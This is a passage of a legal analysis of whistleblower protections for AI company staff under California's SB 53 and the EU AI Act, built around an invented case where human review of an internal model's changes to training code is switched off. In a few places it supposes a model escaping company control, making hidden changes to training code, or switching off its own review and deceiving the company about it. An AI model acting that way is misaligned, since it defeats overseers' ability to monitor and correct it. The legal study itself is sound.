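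LawAI points out that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one employee who had access to them. Publishing details of a dangerous ability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

The need to protect confidential information is a reason to limit who can receive it, and SB 53 already does that by protecting reports only to government authorities and certain people inside the company. It is a weaker reason to exclude contractors, who could give the same information to the same officials. Federal law already gives people immunity from trade-secret claims when they confidentially tell officials about a suspected violation of law. Excluding contractors also does little to keep secrets among a few trusted safety staff, because any employee can report a violation, and those reports may contain just as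 much confidential information.

### Who counts as a covered employee

It is still unclear how many employees can use the danger route. According to LawAI, a narrow reading covers only members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. A broad reading also covers anyone with some responsibility for information security, because theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident and security staff help prevent it.

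The San Francisco Public Press says the definition excludes thousands of low- and mid-level employees. But the statute doesn't mention seniority, and a junior engineer who runs safety tests is responsible for assessing risk in a way that a senior sales executive isn't. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way are probably covered.

The text gives some support to the broader reading. It covers people responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk, and a person can address a risk without "safety" in their job title. The Labor Code also counts some thefts of weights that only damage property, which brings more of the security staff's work within the definition. And the legislature directed courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. A company could reply that "responsible" must exclude somebody, or lawmakers would not have replaced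 "employee" with a narrower term. That is a good argument against covering everyone, but not against covering most safety and security staff.

In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) expects the law's qualifications to make lawsuits long and expensive, because companies will interpret each qualification narrowly. While the correct reading remains uncertain, even an employee who would eventually win may not want to spend years establishing what their job was.

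### Whether harm must come first

In December 2025, the San Francisco Public Press wrote that SB 53 "creates a misleading impression of broad whistleblower protections". It said the law protects employees only if a problem has already caused injury or death, or if they predict an AI catastrophe. A table comparing SB 53 with other laws lists reports made before harm occurs as "not protected".

The statute contradicts that entry. The newspaper treats the four kinds of critical safety incident as the only things that employees may report, even though the same table also lists violations of law. Section 1107.1 uses the term only to define who is covered. A covered employee may report a danger from a catastrophic risk, which by definition may not have caused any harm yet. A violation of SB 53 doesn't have to hurt anyone either. A company breaks the law as soon as it stops following its framework,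 and any employee may report it.

Wiener's answer was closer to the law's text when the newspaper asked whether employees could report a problem before harm occurred. "I think it would be before or after," he said. The newspaper replied that this was true only of catastrophic scenarios, which overlooks reports that a company violated the law. It also quoted Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy, who said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The law requires reasonable cause to believe, not proof, although an employee does need evidence of a very large potential harm.

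But the newspaper is largely right about smaller dangers. Suppose an employee believes that an internal model could escape the company's control and kill ten people, but the company has broken no law. Ten deaths are too few for the report to be protected as a warning of danger, and there is no violation to report. If the model later kills somebody, the company must report the incident to the state within 15 days, and employees would have a violation to report only if it failed to do so. LawAI similarly criticizes the law for not protecting people who warn about the risk of a critical safety incident, even through internal channels.

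The newspaper is also right that workers in other industries are better protected. It found that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard, even if nobody has broken the law. That undercuts Wiener's claim that SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect reports about unsafe but legal practices. New York's general whistleblower law also covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to the public, without requiring 50 potential victims.

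Calling the protection an illusion is therefore an exaggeration. The description is reasonably accurate for dangers that break no law, especially for contractors and for anyone worried about a danger to fewer than 50 people, but it is wrong for broken promises and false statements. It could do harm if an engineer read the article and concluded that the law offered them nothing.

### Changes since the law took effect

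The main questions were still unsettled in early December 2026. No court ruling or official guidance appears to have established who counts as a covered employee, although LawAI predicted the question might end up in court. The legislative history in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) lists only the original enactment, which suggests that lawmakers have not changed the definitions.

Among the dozens of other AI and privacy bills California passed in 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813 create a state-recognised system for auditing AI, including independent verification organisations (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). These auditors may learn things about internal use that few employees know, but SB 53's whistleblower sections don't protect outside auditors.

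After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Its suggestions included requiring developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Сизов. That requirement would also help whistleblowers, because any employee who saw that a developer wasn't monitoring its models in training could report a violation of the law.

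From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of reports from covered employees. The summary may give the first indication of how the office interprets "covered employee". The statute doesn't require it to include reports that other employees make under section 1102.5, so it could omit reports made under the provision that most staff would have to use.

### The three people in San Francisco

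The infrastructure engineer can use the violation route because they know that the promised reviews have stopped, and SB 53 requires the company to keep that promise. They don't need to show that anybody is in danger or to have seen the confidential summary. But they should read the framework before reporting, because that would give them a reasonable belief that the company had broken the law, rather than just a complaint about engineering practice.

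This engineer has no safety duties, so they probably can't use the danger route. A lawyer might argue that someone who helps run the model's systems also helps keep its weights secure, but the engineer would be unwise to rely on that argument when the violation route is available.

The safety researcher is almost certainly a covered employee, since studying the models' risks means assessing them. They can report the missing review as a violation under either section of the Labor Code. If they contributed to the risk assessment and have seen the summary, they can also report the apparently false statement.

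The researcher would have more trouble with the danger route. An unreviewed model could change the training code in ways that help it or a later model evade control, but a missing safeguard doesn't prove that the model would do this, or that more than 50 people would be at risk if it did. The researcher's case would be stronger if tests had shown the model making hidden changes. If the model itself had switched off the review and deceived the company about it, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, that would be a critical safety incident. A company that had discovered it three weeks ago would have missed the 15-day deadline for reporting it.

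Both employees' protection depends heavily on what the company chose to promise. If its framework had never mentioned human review and the company had told the state nothing about it, the engineer would probably have no protection under either route, and the researcher would have to rely on the danger route. Luskin notes that California's courts also let employees sue when a company fires them for reasons that conflict with public policy, which might help the engineer. But LawAI warns that even lawyers often find it hard to predict whether such judge-made protections will apply.

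The evaluator has the weakest position, because both routes protect employees and the evaluator is a contractor, who may nevertheless know more about the model's dangerous behaviour than the engineer does. However, LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises AI developers to check their suppliers' contracts as well as their own, because California defines employees broadly and can treat two companies as joint employers of the same person. If the evaluator works for a testing firm, the AI company might therefore share that firm's responsibilities as an employer.

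An evaluator who can't establish any of this could still report the suspected violation to the government in confidence and be immune from a trade-secret claim. But neither section of the Labor Code would stop the company from ending the contract.

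## Deciding whether a report is protected in the European Union

EU law protects almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, so their job description hardly matters. But the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, doesn't clearly state whether it applies to a model that a company uses only internally. An engineer in Dublin who wants to report that their company has switched off human review of such a model may therefore have no breach to report, even though they are among the people the law protects.

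### How the AI Act came under the Whistleblower Directive

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Directive to breaches of the Act. The article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, adds no tests for whether a report is protected.

Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, the European Commission held that the Directive did not automatically protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act, as Pingen explained in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). Such a report could still qualify if it also concerned product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. In *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, argued that the AI Act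 was itself a product-safety law and so already covered by the Directive. That argument now matters only to people who reported before 2 August 2026.

The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not delay whistleblower protection, which was due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force six days before that date and postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also changed the timetable for prohibited practices and for a group of articles near the end of the Act that amend other EU laws, but it did not change Article 87, which covers whistleblower protection, or its starting date. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models also began on 2 August, and Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, found that the amendments did not affect them.

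Each member state passes its own laws to carry out a directive, and an employee normally relies on those laws against an employer. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for the Future of Life Institute's website on the AI Act, found that every member state had adopted such a law by July 2025. However, the Commission had not confirmed that those laws met the Directive's standards, and in 2024 it reported that several states needed to improve the range of breaches they covered and their protection against retaliation. When Koivula and Koch wrote, member states had not yet added the AI Act to these laws.

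How much this delay matters depends on how a state wrote its law. A law that covers breaches of legal obligations in general already includes breaches of the AI Act, but one that lists EU laws individually may need to be amended to add the Act. An employee in a state with an outdated list could argue that Article 87 protects them anyway, because the AI Act is a regulation and applies directly in every member state. The employer could reply that Article 87 only refers to a directive, and that a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company.

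Ireland has a general law. Its Protected Disclosures Act 2014 covers a failure to comply with any legal obligation, other than one in the worker's own contract, and danger to any individual's health or safety. The Act applies wherever the wrongdoing happened and whichever country's law governs it. The Dublin engineer is therefore more likely to be protected than someone in a state that does only what the Directive requires.

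### Protected people and the test of belief

The Directive protects many more kinds of people than SB 53 does. Besides employees, it covers contractors, suppliers, self-employed people, shareholders, managers, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and people who have left the job. It also protects those who help someone report, along with colleagues and relatives whom the employer might punish instead. Koivula and Koch point out that only individuals count as helpers, so a charity that advises a whistleblower gets no protection of its own.

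These people are protected even if they have no responsibility for safety. An evaluator who tests models under a contract governed by Irish law would have the same basic protection as a safety researcher employed by the AI company. AI companies in California worried that protected insiders would expose trade secrets. The Directive addresses that concern by allowing someone making a report to reveal a trade secret only if this is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest. It also excludes certain national security matters and confidential communications between lawyers and their clients.

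The reporter must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it and that it concerned a breach within the Directive's scope. They don't need proof, and they keep their protection even if an investigation finds no breach. This standard is close to California's "reasonable cause to believe". The Directive also counts an attempt to get around a rule's purpose as a breach, which could help an employee whose company had renamed a working system a "prototype" to avoid its duties.

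The Directive has no equivalent of SB 53's danger route, though. An employee who reports a practice that is dangerous but lawful must look for protection in national law, such as Ireland's. The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has a reporting tool, and the Commission welcomes reports through it about breaches and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". This invitation could mislead people, since the Directive does not protect someone merely because officials might want the information.

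### Arguments that the Act covers internal use

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary first posted in December 2025, is the most detailed analysis of whether the Act covers internal use. It concludes that the Act probably covers most internal use but says the question is still open. Koivula and Koch are more cautious, and write that it is unclear whether reports about risks arising only from internal use would qualify for protection.

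The Act treats an AI system differently from a general-purpose AI model. A model is the trained network, while a system combines one or more models with the software, interfaces and tools that let people use them. Pistillo finds four ways the Act could apply to an internal system.

| Part of Article 2 | Internal use it could cover | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a system into service | A developer from any country supplies a system "for own use in the Union" | Nobody has settled what "in the Union" requires |
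| Placing a system on the market | A developer supplies a system for use in its own business in the EU | This strains the ordinary meaning of "market" and leaves little difference from putting a system into service |
| Using a system in the EU | An EU company, or a foreign company's EU staff, use the system at work | The user must be established or located in the EU |
| Using a system's output in the EU | Staff in the EU use research that a system produced in another country | The output must reach the EU |

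The argument from "own use" is the most straightforward, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes those words and does not require an outside customer. The argument from output is the broadest, because under it a company could run a system entirely in California and still come under the Act by sending the results to its Dublin office.

A reporter usually needs to show that the Act covers the model as well as the internal system. The duties most relevant to dangerous internal use apply to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". The Act's heaviest duties for systems apply to high-risk ones, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and a system that edits training code is probably not high-risk. The 2026 amendments also postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

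That is harder, because Article 2 applies the Act to general-purpose models that a company places on the market and doesn't mention putting them into service. Pistillo relies on Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. Under this recital, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into the developer's own system and puts that system into service. An internal model can't do much AI research without access to code, computing power and other tools, and providing that access generally means building the model into a system. On this reading, only models that a company hasn't yet built into a working system would stay outside the Act.

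Kwon and Casper read the Act in much the same way but note that key boundaries "remain untested". Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would have a strange result, because the Act would cover a company's weaker, specialised internal systems but not its general-purpose ones, which are usually more capable and more dangerous.

### Arguments that the Act does not cover it

Recital 97 also exempts a company from the duties for models when it uses its own model only for internal work that is "not essential" to supplying customers with a product or service and doesn't affect people's rights. This exemption is the most awkward part of the recital for this argument, and Pistillo mentions it only briefly. A company could rely on it even after building the model into a system. A reporter who cites another part of the recital as authority can hardly ignore the exemption, because it follows from that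 part.

Much therefore depends on the word "essential". A model that drafts the company's holiday policy isn't essential to any product. A model that writes the code for training commercial AI systems is much more closely connected to what the company sells, but the company could say that its engineers would manage without it. That reply becomes less convincing as companies rely more on their models. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, for example, so Anthropic would find it difficult to call that work inessential. Pistillo also points out that the Commission's guidelines give a model "used for internal processes" as an example of one placed on the market. This suggests that the Commission doesn't regard all internal use as exempt.

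Two exclusions in Article 2 could also put internal use outside the Act's scope. One, Article 2(6), exempts models and systems that a company specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. An AI company might argue that this covers models used for automated AI research. Pistillo disagrees, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products, and because a model that also writes marketing copy or reviews contracts has more than one purpose.

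The Act doesn't define either kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a test from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH treats research as scientific when it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Research on developing a product or improving its manufacture falls into a separate category. Applied to AI, the test would exempt a small model that researchers train to deceive so they can study deception, but it would not exempt work on using computer chips more efficiently to train commercial models.

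The analogy is useful but limited. Pistillo concedes that some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and that the EU's data protection law doesn't define scientific research by scale. Purpose is also hard to use as a test, since a discovery about how models learn may become part of next year's product. Even so, the words "specifically" and "sole" make the exemption narrow. A general-purpose model that a company uses for its daily programming would be unlikely to qualify. The case is harder when a company builds a system only for science on top of a general-purpose model, because Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models and might exempt the system but not the model.

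Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads this as exempting work done on a model before anyone uses it, but not work the model does afterwards. This reading fits the text, but it assumes that a company can say when development ended and use began. Kwon and Casper doubt that there is always such a moment, since a model may gradually go from an experiment to something the company depends on. A company that wanted to avoid the Act could keep describing its model as under test. This might not work, because the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that edits code the company actually uses is not working in a simulation.

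The European Parliament and Council didn't settle these questions in the 2026 amendments, which left both exclusions unchanged. The amendments gave the AI Office sole authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including when that company is also the user. This shows that lawmakers considered companies' use of their own systems, but it doesn't prove that purely internal systems are covered, because a company can also sell a system that it uses.

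The Act probably covers a general-purpose model that does substantial work on a company's commercial AI systems, as long as the model, its users or its output have some connection with the EU. The case for coverage is much weaker for a model that a few researchers use only to study how models behave.

### From coverage to a breach

Even if the Act covers the model, the reporter must still point to a duty that the company has broken. For models with systemic risk, the most relevant duties are in Article 55, which requires the developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Koivula and Koch give inadequate cybersecurity as an example of a breach that an employee could report. Article 55 does not specifically require a human to review changes to training code, so an employee would have to argue that without this review, the company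 was no longer dealing adequately with a systemic risk.

A report may be protected regardless of whether the Act covers internal use. Pistillo separates the question of internal use from a developer's duties for a model it sells, because those duties begin during development, before the model's release. Suppose an unreleased model is making unreviewed changes to the code for a model that the company will sell in Europe. An employee could report this as a failure to manage the commercial model's risks. Whether the Act covers the unreleased model would then matter much less, because the unreviewed changes would be a fault in how the company developed its product.

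The voluntary Code of Practice on general-purpose AI describes in more detail how to manage these risks, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter treats a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. Signatories agree to assess such risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing or using the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. When they report on a model to the AI Office, they describe how they have used it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

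Kwon and Casper find a large gap in these commitments. Companies must submit the detailed reports only when they place a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the AI Office mainly receives a high-level description of the company's procedures, along with reports of any serious incidents. An employee would therefore find little in these documents to correct about that particular model.

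The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture, in Measure 8.3, include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe is true. The protection from retaliation is broader than the Directive's in one respect, because the information can concern a risk without any breach. But it is an example of good practice, and a worker who lost their job couldn't rely on it as they could on a statute.

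A company can depart from the Code without breaching the AI Act, because it may meet its duties in another way. In the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council describe such codes as having "limited legal effect" and say that following one does not create a presumption of compliance. But if a company signed the Code and then ignored a measure on risk assessment without replacing it, an employee would have good evidence that the company was also breaching Article 55.

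In California, breaking a promise in the framework is itself a violation. Under EU law, the same broken promise is evidence about risk management, and somebody still has to connect it to a duty in the AI Act. But a company can't escape Article 55 by promising very little.

### Reporting a breach that turns out not to be one

Suppose that the Dublin engineer correctly reports that the review is missing, but a court later decides that the Act never applied to the model. The Directive can still protect the engineer if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was within the Directive's scope.

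The disagreement among specialists probably helps the engineer. If a long legal commentary can argue for coverage and still call the question open, a court could hardly expect a software engineer to have known the answer. The engineer would have a stronger case if they had read the relevant provisions or taken legal advice before reporting, and a weaker one if they knew that the company had built and used the model solely for a scientific experiment.

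But no court appears to have decided whether a mistaken view of the Act's scope is reasonable in a case about internal use, and an employer with good lawyers would argue that it isn't. The engineer would also have disclosed confidential information about something that proved not to be a breach. They can limit that risk by reporting only what is needed to show that the review stopped and why it mattered, and by leaving out the model's design. The AI Whistleblower Initiative adds that a reporter can keep their protection even if the AI Office turns out to be the wrong authority. The Initiative is well informed but not neutral, since it advised on the AI Office's reporting policies and its founder, Koch, co-wrote the guide for the Future of Life Institute.

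### Staff outside the EU

The AI Act has a wider geographic reach than the Whistleblower Directive. A company in California can break the Act by the way it uses a model, but that doesn't give its Californian employees European protection. Protection doesn't depend on citizenship. The AI Whistleblower Initiative explains that the Directive protects people whose contracts are governed by EU law. Koivula and Koch describe a slightly broader rule, which protects people who work in the EU under a foreign contract when they report a breach of EU law, as well as people who work elsewhere under an EU employment contract.

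The more generous version is probably right for employees based in Europe. EU rules on cross-border contracts generally stop an employer from using a foreign contract to remove the mandatory protections of the country where the employee habitually works. But neither version helps most of the people who could report unsafe internal use, because the staff who build and run American companies' models mostly work in the United States under American contracts. Although the Directive protects many more kinds of worker than SB 53 does, far fewer of the workers it protects are likely to have seen unsafe internal use.

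Secrecy inside companies makes this worse. If a company keeps its training code within a closed team in San Francisco, its legally protected staff in Dublin have nothing to report, because only the San Francisco team, which European law doesn't protect, has the evidence. European contractors may be a partial exception. If a company hires a testing firm in Paris to evaluate an internal model, that firm's staff have both the information and the protection.

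### The engineer in Dublin and a colleague in San Francisco

If the Dublin office uses the unreleased model, or code that the model has changed, the engineer can reasonably argue that the AI Act applies. The engineer can then report that the company has stopped managing a systemic risk, and should mention any model on the European market whose training code is affected. The false summary the company sent to California's Office of Emergency Services does not breach the AI Act, but it would help show that managers considered the review important.

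Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act covers breaches of foreign law, so the engineer could also report the company's violation of SB 53 without having to settle what the AI Act means by "essential" or "scientific".

The infrastructure engineer in San Francisco can also write to the AI Office, anonymously if they prefer. The AI Whistleblower Initiative gives reasons why an American might want to, including the AI Office's technical expertise and confidentiality rules. But the Directive won't protect the engineer if the company identifies them, and Californian law may not either. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers violations of state, federal and local rules, so a breach of the AI Act doesn't count. The engineer could argue that the letter also revealed a violation of SB 53, but the section protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency", and it's unclear whether a European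 one qualifies. The federal immunity from trade-secret claims wouldn't cover the letter, because it applies to confidential disclosures to federal, state and local officials, not EU ones.

The engineer would be much safer sending the same letter to California's Attorney General and describing the broken promise as a violation of SB 53. Sending a copy to Brussels as well might bring in a regulator with more expertise, but it would let the company claim that it had fired the engineer for sending that copy.

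## Choosing where to report and what the recipient can do

An employee with a problem to report still has to decide whom to tell. California law protects a report only if it goes to certain people or bodies, and EU law sets conditions for going public. Recipients also differ in what they can do. In the invented case, a manager could switch the human review back on within minutes. A regulator might need months to establish that the review was off, but could penalise the company if its managers didn't want to restore it.

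The table compares the options for staff at a large frontier developer. A "violation" is a suspected breach of law, and a "danger" is a catastrophic risk where nobody has broken the law.

| Recipient | Who can use it | Anonymity | Deadlines | Legal protection | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Any employee | None | None | Violations: all employees. Dangers: covered employees | Can often fix the fault directly |
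| SB 53 internal channel | Covered employees, and others if the company lets them | Required | Monthly updates | Same, if the belief was reasonable | Depends on management |
| California's Attorney General | Anyone | Hotline callers' names stay confidential during the initial review | None | Same | Can sue over violations of SB 53 |
| Office of Emergency Services | Anyone, for critical safety incidents | Confidential portal | None | Violations only | Can review reports and pass them on |
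| Federal authority | Depends on the agency | Depends on the agency | Depends on the agency | Violations: all employees. Dangers: covered employees | Depends on the agency |
| EU AI Office | People who work with AI developers, in any country | Yes | 7 and 14 working days, then 3 months | Breaches of EU law, for people whom EU law protects | Can demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines |
| Press or public | Anyone | Depends on the journalist | None | California: none explicit. EU: under conditions | Publicity only |

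### Telling the company

Most whistleblowers seem to try their employer first. Three-quarters of the people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021 had done so, according to *AI Companies*, an appeal by the AI Whistleblower Initiative for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. A journalist writing in Transformer describes the same pattern among sources, who usually complain informally, then try an official channel, and approach the media only when both have failed. Both observations cover only people who eventually went outside their organization, so they leave out employees whose managers fixed the problem or who gave up.

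Asking a manager is quick and may turn up a good explanation, but it also reveals who is asking. If a regulator contacts the company a week later, the company will have an obvious suspect. SB 53 doesn't require employees to report internally first, which LawAI considers one of the law's advantages.

An employee who wants to tell the company about a problem anonymously can use the internal channel. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every large frontier developer to provide a "reasonable internal process" for such reports from covered employees. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any who are accused in a report. LawAI values these quarterly updates because they let the board see employees'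 concerns and check how the channel is working.

These intervals are long for a fault that matters every day. If the invented company shared its reports just before the engineer wrote, its directors might not hear about the missing review for three months. The exception for people accused of wrongdoing is also narrow. If a senior researcher who isn't a company officer had switched off the review, the section wouldn't stop that person from helping to investigate the complaint. LawAI notes that the law doesn't explain what makes a process "reasonable". It worries that employees will avoid a channel run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who might be the subject of a report.

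### Where the internal channel leaves a reporter exposed

A good-faith belief is enough to use the channel, but a retaliation claim under SB 53 requires reasonable cause. Suppose the safety researcher sees a strange pattern in the logs and sincerely concludes that the model is hiding changes to the training code, when a colleague could have shown in five minutes that a broken clock caused the pattern. The researcher was entitled to submit the report, but a court might find the belief unreasonable without that basic check. If the company had identified and fired the researcher, SB 53 might offer no remedy.

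An easier test for using the channel makes some sense, since companies should want to hear about weak early signs of danger. But people who report such signs depend most on staying anonymous.

It is also uncertain whether SB 53 protects every report made through a company's internal channel. The act protects a covered employee who tells a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but it doesn't list the channel itself. A company lawyer who receives reports through the channel may have no authority over the reporter and no responsibility for critical safety incidents. If the report concerns a violation, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code would probably protect it, because that section covers reports to any employee with authority to investigate. If it concerns a danger, the company could argue that the report went to the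 wrong person. A court might well reject that argument, because the legislature said the act should be interpreted liberally, but a careful reporter could avoid the issue by copying in a senior member of the safety team.

Anonymity is also difficult when few people can use the channel. Suppose 60 covered employees have access and four of them know that the review is off. However secure the software is, a report about the review must have come from one of those four. If the company opened the channel to everyone, there might be 20 engineers who also knew, and a manager guessing at random would be right one time in 24 instead of one in four. LawAI thinks companies will probably be able to identify internal reporters, especially if they keep other staff out of the channel, and points out that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them to try.

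A company that wants its staff to trust the channel therefore has a good reason to open it to everyone. LawAI believes that section 1102.5 already protects any employee who reports a violation through the channel, but the company decides who can use it.

SB 53 also requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either with a notice in the workplace or in writing at least once a year. Luskin, who otherwise criticises the law, considers these notices a step forward. If an employer later denied that an employee was covered, the employee could use an individual written notice as evidence that the company had previously thought they were.

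### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise their staff

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a public row over its restrictive non-disclosure agreements. Transformer described the policy as general, with few specific guarantees, and criticised OpenAI for routing reports through the legal team that would also defend the company. In December 2025, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish its own policy.

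Both companies described their policies in a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Both said that their investigators could examine senior management and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. If OpenAI's account is accurate, its legal team has less control over investigations than Transformer suggests. Both companies also offered anonymous reporting with technical protections, and accepted reports about breaches of their safety frameworks and about credible safety concerns that involved no policy violation.

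Anthropic said its policy also covered misleading statements to outsiders and differences between what it says publicly and what it does internally. OpenAI did not select that option. An OpenAI employee could still report a false summary like the invented company's as a suspected legal violation, but a misleading statement that was legal might fall outside the policy.

The survey also asked whether the companies protected staff who went to outsiders such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels failed. Both said they did so fully. But in its explanation, OpenAI mentioned only government agencies that enforce the law, and said its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures, so employees can't rely on its answer as permission to talk to journalists. Anthropic said its agreements contained no confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses that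 could deter people from disclosing safety concerns.

OpenAI's policy set no deadlines for acknowledging, updating or resolving a report. Google DeepMind said its policy promised an acknowledgement within seven days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90, and let staff go to regulators if it missed those deadlines. SB 53 has since required large developers to give monthly updates to covered employees who file reports, but it sets no deadline for finishing an investigation.

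The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google an average score of 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The top three differed widely on individual criteria. Anthropic and Google each received 10 for the range of people they protected, while OpenAI received 3. OpenAI received 10 for making its policy easy to find, while Anthropic, which hadn't yet published one, received 0. A contractor would care much more about the range of people protected than about the average.

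Ratings like these also depend on the criteria and on which companies are compared. AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands that placed Google among the bottom three.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, distinguished more clearly between the companies. For governance and accountability, seven outside experts gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Three of the four measures in that category concern whistleblowing, and they cover each company's record as well as its written policy. The Index described Meta's policy scores as reasonable but said the company had undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

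Records of how companies handle reports would be better evidence than policies, but AIWI found that none of the six AI developers it rated published them. In a 2024 study of about 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Large frontier developers should find it easy to publish such statistics, since SB 53 already requires them to compile reports and responses for their directors. The statistics would need careful interpretation, because a company that receives no reports may have no problems or may have frightened its staff out of reporting them.

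### California's Attorney General

Only the Attorney General can sue a company for violating SB 53's rules for developers. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers and can reach $1 million per violation. The invented company might face two violations, one for ignoring its framework and one for the false summary, unless a court counted each unreviewed change separately. A company with more than $500 million in revenue could easily pay $2 million, but it might worry about being publicly sued for misleading the state.

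Employees can reach the Attorney General's office through a telephone hotline that serves every industry. California's *Labor Code section 1102.7* requires the Attorney General to refer calls to the appropriate government authority for "review and possible investigation". Officials must keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential, but only during the initial review. LawAI is right that the law doesn't guarantee anonymity, but its claim that California's external channels have no confidentiality requirements is too strong for the hotline.

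Covered employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist or competitor can't obtain them with a records request. But the Attorney General may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Officials must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. That list doesn't include the risk of identifying the employee. An employee who wants to stay anonymous should leave identifying details out of the report rather than rely on officials to remove them.

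The law also sets no deadline for the Attorney General to reply or investigate. Bullock and Arnold warned in April 2025 that, without a dedicated office and procedures, there might be no clear chain of command for handling whistleblowers' information, and officials might ignore it. A general hotline only partly addresses that concern, because an operator who hears that "human review of changes to the training code is off" has to recognise a possible violation of an AI law and send the report to the right person.

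According to Ganz and Koch, the office announced that it was recruiting an AI expert for this work, at a time when expertise in California's government "barely exists". Attorney General Rob Bonta later told Reuters that the office was building an AI accountability programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. By then, his office had sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualised images that its chatbot Grok had produced. The xAI case shows that the office can act quickly against an AI company, but anyone could see those images. To assess a report about internal use, the office would need staff who could judge technical evidence that only the company controlled.

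From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of covered employees' reports. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Attorney General to anonymise and aggregate the information and to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or an employee's confidentiality. It doesn't require the office to say how many reports led to action. If only two or three people report in the first year, even a summary of what they reported might identify them, so the early editions may contain little more than the number of reports.

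### The Office of Emergency Services

The Office of Emergency Services holds the confidential summaries of internal-use risk, so it could notice that an employee's account contradicted what the company had told the state. But its reporting system is designed for critical safety incidents. According to the office's page about SB 53, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, members of the public can report these incidents confidentially through its portal. The form must ask for the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, and switching off a review without harming anyone doesn't qualify.

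Under SB 53, the office must review incident reports from developers but "may" review reports from the public. An employee's report through the public portal could therefore legally go unread.

Protection is also narrower for reports to the Office of Emergency Services. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a violation to the office, because it is a government agency, but SB 53 doesn't list it among the recipients for reports of danger. LawAI finds this odd, since companies must send their own incident reports there. A safety researcher worried about a lawful but dangerous practice would have to tell the Attorney General instead, although the office has more of the information needed to judge the danger.

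The office's technical staffing is hard to assess from outside. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the November 2026 study by Ziosi and colleagues, has since joined the office, so it has at least one person who has studied in detail how to implement SB 53. Another co-author has joined Anthropic. Governments have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the companies they supervise.

### A federal authority

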